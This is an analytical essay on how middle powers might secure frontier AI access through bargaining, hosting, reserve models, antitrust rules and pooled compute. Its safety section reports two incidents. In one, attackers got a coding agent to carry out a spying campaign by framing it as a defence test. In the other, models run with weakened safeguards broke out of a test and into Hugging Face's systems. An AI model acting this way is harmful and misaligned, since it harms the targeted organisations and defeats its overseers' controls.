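Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has argued in a series of essays that "middle powers" should trade what they have for frontier AI. These are countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada, which have substantial economies but much less power than the United States or China. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns them against assuming that strong AI will be available everywhere, which would leave them scrambling for access at the last minute, and against concluding that each country must build its own.

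In *Forging a Pax Silica*, named after an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, he argues that mutual dependence should hold such a trade together more reliably than shared values or strategic logic, as long as allies keep producing something America wants. Values and strategic logic, he says, have not protected alliances from changes in national politics.

Leicht's *Alliance Engine* applies this idea to European industry. According to the economist Cristina Caffarra, who quotes the essay to attack it, Leicht argues that Europe lacks American developers' models, but its manufacturers have data and expertise that those developers need and lack. He wants governments to use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures between the manufacturers and the developers. Europe would also host data centres that American companies struggle to build at home.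 Europeans would share in the growth and "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return".

This is a good argument about incentives. If a developer only sells tokens to a German car maker, it loses one customer's fees by cutting the car maker off. If the two companies have built a factory system together, the developer also loses its own product. It would then have a reason to keep the service running regardless of the contract's wording, and to lobby Washington against restrictions.

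Countries differ in how much they can offer. When Leicht made his case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the interviewer remarked that bargaining was fairly easy for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and asked what other countries should do. Those three have companies that make chips or the machines and materials for producing them. Chatham House, a British think tank, advises countries to look for one or two such specialities, invest in them and exchange them for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

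### Caffarra's reply

Caffarra, a competition economist, wants Europe to build its own AI infrastructure. She answered Leicht in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* and *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (both 2026). She agrees that Europe needs more compute and that its industrial knowledge is valuable, but she objects to combining that knowledge with models and machines that American companies control.

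Caffarra argues that income from a partnership goes to whichever side has more bargaining power, which depends on outside options. Once a factory runs on one developer's model, it has none. The model would need access to the company's processes, trade secrets, prices, profit margins and correspondence, and she doubts that this information would stay in Europe. A contract cannot settle the matter in advance because circumstances change.

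An invented example shows where she and Leicht disagree. A machine-tool maker and an AI developer can earn $100 million a year together. Without the partnership, the maker could earn $50 million using an open-weight model, and the developer could earn $20 million with another manufacturer. Working together therefore adds $30 million. If they split that equally, the maker gets $65 million and the developer $35 million. Later they renegotiate on the same principle:

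| Situation | Maker's outside option | Developer's outside option | Maker's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they integrate their systems | $50 million | $20 million | $65 million | $35 million |
| Afterwards, if only the maker is locked in | $10 million | $40 million | $35 million | $65 million |
| Afterwards, if both are locked in | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |

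Caffarra expects something like the second row, where the maker has rebuilt its factory around the model and the developer has learned enough to help a competitor. Leicht hopes for the third row, where the maker's share is still smaller than at the start, but the developer is less likely to cut the maker off because it would now lose $40 million by doing so, compared with $15 million before.

Caffarra's main evidence is Europe's experience with American platforms. European businesses expected search engines and app stores to treat them fairly, because the platforms needed websites and apps. But there were two app stores and two million apps, so neither store needed any particular app.

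A big manufacturer is harder to replace than an app, and it can keep a second developer's model ready. Companies rely on long-term contracts all the time, so Caffarra goes too far when she says they are almost never enforceable. But she is right that a contract signed today cannot cover every future change in price or quality. It also does not bind the developer's government.

The maker's $50 million outside option in the first row depends on having somewhere to run an open-weight model. Caffarra's argument therefore supports European-owned hardware, even though she opposes giving American companies incentives to build data centres in return for access. Deutsche Telekom opened one possible site in Munich in February 2026. According to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), the company planned and built its Industrial AI Cloud in six months to reduce reliance on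 American providers. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model there can still use an American model for harder work, and can fall back on the open-weight model if the American provider's terms get worse.

Leicht became less confident in leverage and integration after the American government shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. In *The Moonshot*, written that weekend, he still called them the best option, but wrote that no interdependence or economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration". A joint venture gives a developer an incentive to behave well, but gives much less of one to officials who act within hours for domestic reasons and who, in Leicht's view, had not seriously considered the effect on allies.

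Leicht then estimated the cost of the alternative, a frontier developer owned by a coalition of middle powers. He put it at about $500 billion over four years, including roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, and warned that his hardware figures could be off by a lot. He invited readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan could never work. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that the same countries first try the cheaper option of pooling their chokepoints and negotiating for access together. Even if that worked only for a while, they would then have an alliance in place to build the developer.

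### Leverage that may work only once

A country can lose bargaining power by using it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. It lists critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as things countries might bargain with. But it describes leverage as potentially "a depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it, or even threaten to, only once before companies find other suppliers.

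The longer a replacement takes, the longer the threat works. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if a host shut down a large data centre, the developer could build another in the United States in about 24 months, or sooner if it already had projects under way. Any other host that made a similar threat would then look risky too, and new investment would go elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is far harder to replace because no other company makes its most advanced machines. A country with a company like that can bargain for many years, while a country that offers only land and power can do so for perhaps two.

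*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a country's need to bargain depends on the speed of progress and on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, a country can manage with open-weight models. If the gap is large and progress is fast, a position in the supply chain is most valuable, but it would also be hardest to use as leverage, because the United States then has the strongest reasons to restrict its best models.

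The Stanford memo leaves open which kinds of leverage have actually won countries better access. A few cases give some idea.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has offered American AI companies more than any other country has. In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) calls it the largest such campus outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium behind the campus and is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the American company Oracle are to operate.

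The chips come from the United States, and exporting them requires its government's permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the UAE used the campus to put pressure on Washington, US officials could refuse the next licence.

Progress has been slower than the announcements suggested. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still only "expected" to start operating that year (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). A month earlier, six people had told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war with Iran (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). To defend the hardware it bargains with, the UAE intends to replace the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, fortified sites (Stan, 2026,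 *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

The UAE's strongest assets are energy and money. At full capacity, the planned campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Few governments could commit so much electricity to one project. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in government. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

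These deals let the UAE use OpenAI's models in its public services and probably give it a share of the income, since G42 also hopes to export AI services. As an investor, the UAE may be able to get OpenAI's management to listen to it. But it has no publicly known right to keep using a particular model if OpenAI or the US government objects, and no known say in how OpenAI trains its models.

### The European Union and Switzerland

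The European Union has two programmes for public AI hardware. Its AI factories give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers, together with technical help. The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. That month, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, as many as one gigafactory is meant to have, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who make this comparison, found in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any gigafactory.

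The European Union cannot win concessions with machines that do not exist. Lending or withholding the AI factories' supercomputers also gives it little leverage over closed developers, because they do not depend on them. The factories do help the people who use them, and a start-up can train a small model there without OpenAI's permission.

Switzerland has used public hardware to train its own model. In September 2025, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, along with its training data and methods. They had trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion weights, so like Llama 3 70B, it would barely fit on one H100.

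The Swiss institutions therefore decided what the model learned, a power the UAE did not get from OpenAI. They could include Swiss German and Romansh, exclude text from websites whose owners did not want it used for training, and let outsiders check the result. As with other open-weight models, nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded.

However, Apertus has a fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3 and is much weaker than the leading models. It may be good enough for a ministry that wants to sort letters in four languages, but people in Switzerland who need a frontier model still have to accept a developer's terms. Apertus also gives Switzerland no influence over what OpenAI or Anthropic do, and its effect depends on how many people use it.

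### Did hosting protect anyone in June 2026?

In early June 2026, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy recounts, the American order barred foreign access. It made no exception for allies, countries with American data centres or countries that supplied the chip industry. The first organisations to regain access were all American.

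This was an imperfect test of the Emirati bargain, because the order covered only Anthropic's models, while the UAE's main agreements were with OpenAI, and because Stargate UAE was unfinished. But OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later gave no sign that hosts could count on special treatment.

The fifteen countries had access because a company chose to give it to them. A contract would have been stronger, since a customer can sue a developer that breaks one for commercial reasons. But an American company has to obey an export-control order even if doing so breaks a contract. To be protected from such an order, a host would need a commitment from the American government, and the Stanford memo reports that many countries do not trust such commitments. The memo suggests that without trust, mutual leverage matters more than promises.

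### What the owners obtained, and what won it

Microsoft has the strongest contractual position of any hardware owner. It invested in OpenAI early and supplied most of its computing power for years. In return, it gained the right to run OpenAI's closed models on its own machines and sell their use. In October 2025, the two companies announced an agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to the models until 2032. None of the countries above is known to have rights to specific technology for a fixed period.

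| Owner | Hardware | Operator | What the owner obtained | What won it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE expected in 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle | Chips under licence, use of models, probably income | Energy and money |
| European Union, gigafactories | No construction by June 2026 | None yet | Nothing yet | – |
| Switzerland | Alps, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Control over the training of its own model | Public chips and researchers |
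| Microsoft | A worldwide cloud | Microsoft | Contractual rights to run and sell OpenAI's models | Money and compute, supplied early |

Microsoft's compute mattered because OpenAI needed a lot of it when it had few other ways to get it. A new hardware owner today would be one supplier among many. Even Microsoft's position with OpenAI does not extend to other developers. For example, it has no say over Mythos Preview.

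In the Emirati case, it is hard to say how much the chips themselves contributed. The UAE needed American approval to buy them and won it by offering power, money and a political partnership, so the chips were part of what it received. In Switzerland the chips mattered directly, because researchers used them to train a model without having to ask a developer for anything.

Europe has hardly tried to bargain with its most obvious asset, its customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers could use binding, reciprocal public purchasing to give their own suppliers reliable income. A large group of governments could also refuse to buy from a closed developer until it offered better terms. The market for this already exists, whereas a data centre takes years to build. But the governments could hold out only if their hospitals, tax offices and armies had another model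 to use in the meantime and machines to run it on.

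## Which measures would spread influence, and at what cost?

Hospitals and tax offices can arrange a backup AI model without a new law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises organisations that depend on AI to buy from at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

### A second supplier and a model at home

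The organisation should store the reserve model's file itself, and its country should have enough accelerators to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that renting the model from a host is riskier, because a government can close a host as easily as an API. They also want organisations to practise switching to the reserve model regularly, so that losing a closed model would make a service worse without stopping it. This measure helps the organisation keep using AI if it loses the closed model. It also gets the organisation slightly better terms, since the seller knows that it can leave, but it gives the organisation no say over the closed model's behaviour.

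By rough estimates, a government would spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run models domestically for public services and critical infrastructure, and single-digit millions to adapt an open-weight model to a national language. If a government spent $100 million, half of it on chips at $25,000 each, it would have 2,000 chips, enough for about thirty services of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

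A single organisation can treat the extra cost of running its own machines as an insurance premium. In the earlier Kimi K2 example, this was $64,000 a year more than paying a host, not counting staff. For an organisation that would lose $1 million from three weeks without a model, the machines would be worth buying if it expected such a loss at least once every sixteen years or so.

The reserve model may be much weaker at some jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in a browser component, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so with about twenty of the flaws. A bank that uses a closed model to look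 for weaknesses in its own systems would lose much of that ability if it had to fall back on K3.

### Agreements between governments

Having two suppliers gives a country little protection if one government can restrict both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want countries without frontier developers to negotiate with those that have them. In their proposal, the countries without developers would ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Governments already make similar agreements about energy and defence supplies. An agreement like this would protect the partner country's use of AI and give that country a small part in setting the terms.

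An exemption would cost little money, but the government granting it would want something in return. The UAE, for example, had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. An exemption also might not work in practice. One for Germany might not have kept Fable 5 available to Germans in June 2026, because Anthropic could not yet check users' nationality.

Promises may not reassure anyone, however. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems, even though much of Europe was allied with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI guarantees to be even less credible, because the models belong to private companies. Published criteria would still help a country that distrusted them, because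 its companies could see which models were most at risk before building products on those models.

### Duties to serve and separate ownership

Companies also cut off customers for commercial reasons, and legislators could limit that. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes treating the most concentrated parts of the AI industry as American law has treated railways and telephone networks.

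One option is a duty to serve customers without discrimination. A company under this duty must accept almost everyone and charge them all the same published price, which a regulator sometimes sets. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest the duty could apply to clouds, large models and their APIs, and chip makers while chips are scarce. Under such a duty, Anthropic probably could not have cut off Windsurf over a possible purchase by OpenAI, but it could still have rationed scarce capacity on equal terms.

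This duty would directly limit a developer's power over terms and help people who own no hardware. In the $100 job example, a regulator could cap the closed provider's price for everyone at $30, the most the provider could charge a buyer who has their own machines and a good open-weight model.

The main drawback is that regulators have to supervise companies, either by auditing their conduct or by waiting for complaints. Narechania and Sitaraman note that customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. If regulators set prices too low, developers would have less money for the next model. Lawmakers would also have to decide which refusals to allow, such as turning away a customer who is trying to build a weapon. An export-control order would override the duty to serve customers.

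Separating clouds from model developers would be easier to enforce, because a regulator would only have to check whether a company is in a forbidden line of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they would treat all shippers equally. Under a similar rule for AI, Google would have to give up either its cloud or its models, and Amazon could not both own part of Anthropic and host Claude. Developers would have to replace investments like Amazon's $8 billion with money from other investors. Independent hosts might find it easier to rent chips on fair terms, but developers would still decide who could use their closed models.

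Rules that make systems compatible would cost less. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API that would let customers send the same request to different developers' models. They compare this with the right to keep a phone number when changing phone companies. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes requiring standard APIs for all foundation models sold in Europe and letting customers take their data with them. In the $100 example, removing the switching cost would lower the maximum price the closed provider could charge by $5. The real saving would probably be smaller, because customers would still need to test their software with the new model.

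None of these rules would let hardware owners run closed models, but compulsory licensing could. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists found that the settlement increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. If developers had to license their weights to approved hosts, many more companies could sell access to the best models. But unlike patents, which are public, weights are secret and could leak from any host, as LLaMA's did from researchers. Developers would also have less reason to spend billions on training. Corrigan cites research showing that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it.

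### What the law already requires

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about telephone networks, though it left a narrow exception for some monopolists. Congress has not extended to AI models the old rules that required railways and telephone companies to serve the general public.

The European Union has gone further, mainly with rules for cloud companies. Since September 2025, its Data Act has required these companies to let customers switch to a rival, and it is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers.

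In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally concluded that AWS and Azure were gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds. It cited high switching costs and found that AI tools had become decisive in businesses' choice of cloud, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* explains that, if the designation is confirmed, the Commission could enforce rules on unbundling services and making them compatible with rivals' services. Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären*, reported that the final decision was planned for November. The companies would have six months to comply, so the rules would not bind them before May 2027 even if the decision came on schedule.

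Neither law obliges Anthropic to accept a customer. The Digital Markets Act requires fair and non-discriminatory terms, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. European competition law can punish a dominant company for refusing to supply a customer, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort services into four tiers of sovereignty. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* quotes the Commission's view that American companies' sovereign clouds "do not address the core sovereignty issues". But the proposal would let those companies keep expanding in Europe.

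The US government has adopted something like Woodward and Rogoyski's advice for itself. They point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### Public models and shared machines

Governments can also provide AI themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman recommend a "public option", a state service that competes with private ones. A public cloud that offered open-weight models at cost would give every buyer an alternative to private providers. At the speed Erdil calculated for DeepSeek-V3, the 2,000 chips in the earlier example could generate about a million tokens per second, enough to supply text to about 35,000 people at once.

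The government would then decide who could use the machines and for what. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest sharing that power through a cooperative research cloud that universities, non-profits and the government would own and run together. They warn that a public programme could buy capacity from the big cloud companies and so strengthen them.

A public body that trains its own model also decides what the model learns, but training can cost far more. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They argue that a country with little money would gain more security from basics such as patching software than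 from training models.

Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons with frontier-scale compute. He concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, but he hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to methods those laboratories have overlooked.

Countries can share the cost by pooling compute. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool enough to keep critical services running during a disruption. Members would still need foreign suppliers, but the paper argues that a modest shared reserve would make this dependence "reversible", because they could absorb a cut-off and negotiate their return. This is its reply to the objection that countries which all depend on foreign technology would only be sharing the same weakness.

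A shared reserve works like insurance, and it works poorly when many members need it at once. Insurers can cover many houses because the houses rarely burn down on the same day, but an export-control order could hit every member of the pool together. If ten countries shared enough machines for two, the reserve would be enough when one country lost its supplier but would fall short in a repeat of June 2026. To prepare for that, the members would have to buy more machines or agree in advance whose hospitals and power companies came first.

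### The safety case for central control

A company that runs a model for its customers can watch for misuse, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic argues that all of this is very difficult or impossible once the weights are public.

A case from September 2025 supports this argument. Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By falsely presenting the work as a test of defences, the group got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the agent ran on its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no model provider would have been monitoring its use.

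But the group still broke into a few of its targets using a closed model, and the account comes from the company that sells that model. Closed developers can also cause accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems even though their weights were secret. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who weakened the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

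According to Axios, critics such as David Sacks reply that safety rules can become regulatory capture, because they could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes, which is harder when a few companies control access to AI.

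A safety rule can be right even if it helps the company that proposes it. It deserves more trust if it also binds that company and if someone who doesn't sell AI models enforces it.

### Independent tests and published rules

Anthropic supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, even if they publish the weights. But developers can do much of this evaluation themselves. Independent testers would make it harder for a closed developer to exaggerate the danger of a rival's model or play down the danger of its own.

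The same test would still be harder for open-weight models to pass. The developer of a closed model can often fix a flaw after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Testers of an open-weight model must find flaws before release and assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Anthropic also accepts that testing must be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

Published access rules could make central control less arbitrary. A provider or government could say in advance what it forbids, give reasons when it refuses a customer and let an independent body hear appeals. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that developers also build "differential access" systems that would let allied countries' cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure keep using a model when the public cannot. Lutnick's June 2026 list of approved organisations was an improvised version of this,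 without published criteria.

Some rules could apply to open-weight models too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter in which the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups, observes that most people will use the largest open-weight models through hosts. Those hosts can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. These measures could stop many criminals who have no accelerators of their own, but not a foreign intelligence service that has them.

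Testing and published rules could widen access to most models with little loss of safety. They cannot resolve the conflict between access and safety when a single misuse could be catastrophic, as with a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. Someone would still have to decide whether to withhold such a model, though published rules would let outsiders judge the reasons for the decision.

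### Four possible markets

The best measure also depends on how the market develops. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four scenarios based on two questions: will models become interchangeable, and will it remain expensive to build a competitive one? Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which signed the July letter supporting open weights, though he writes in a personal capacity. His scenarios suggest different priorities:

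| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Is entry expensive? | Who gains, according to Gahntz | Most useful measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Makers and distributors of applications | Easier switching between clouds |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Owners of infrastructure, and some application makers | Public or pooled compute; duties on clouds |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | No | Companies with specialised data and industrial knowledge | Control over industrial data; support for specialised models |
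| Big AI | No | Yes | Frontier developers | Duties to serve; agreements on access; a reserve model |

Suppose a government spends $100 million on public computing. In the Brent Crude AI scenario, only very large companies can afford to make models, but any of their models is good enough. The public machines would be very useful, as long as someone released good weights. In Big AI, the same machines would run models well behind the best, and the government might gain more from regulating or bargaining with the developers.

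The evidence from 2026 fits more than one scenario. Models may already be interchangeable for the insurance clerk's summaries, but not for the bank's security work, where open-weight models were further behind.

This uncertainty makes large bets risky. *Europe 2031*, a widely discussed scenario, describes the harm Europe could suffer by failing to act on AI. The newsletter writer Frederike objects that it leaves out the harm of acting on its assumptions if they turn out to be wrong. In that case, Europe could spend billions and become even more dependent on three American cloud providers.

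Gahntz recommends starting with measures that help in most or all of the scenarios. These include requiring compatible systems, making it cheaper to leave a cloud, using public purchasing to support alternatives and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. For example, a government that subsidised a data centre could require it to rent some of its chips to independent hosts. Such measures would mostly widen use and improve buyers' terms, but would not give anyone a say in how a closed model behaves.

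Gahntz also concludes that chip makers and compute providers gain in all four scenarios. If so, spreading hardware ownership could spread income even in the Big AI scenario, where owners could rent machines to developers whose models they cannot control. But most of that income might go to Nvidia and the largest clouds, and a new owner can lose money even with full order books, as Nscale has.
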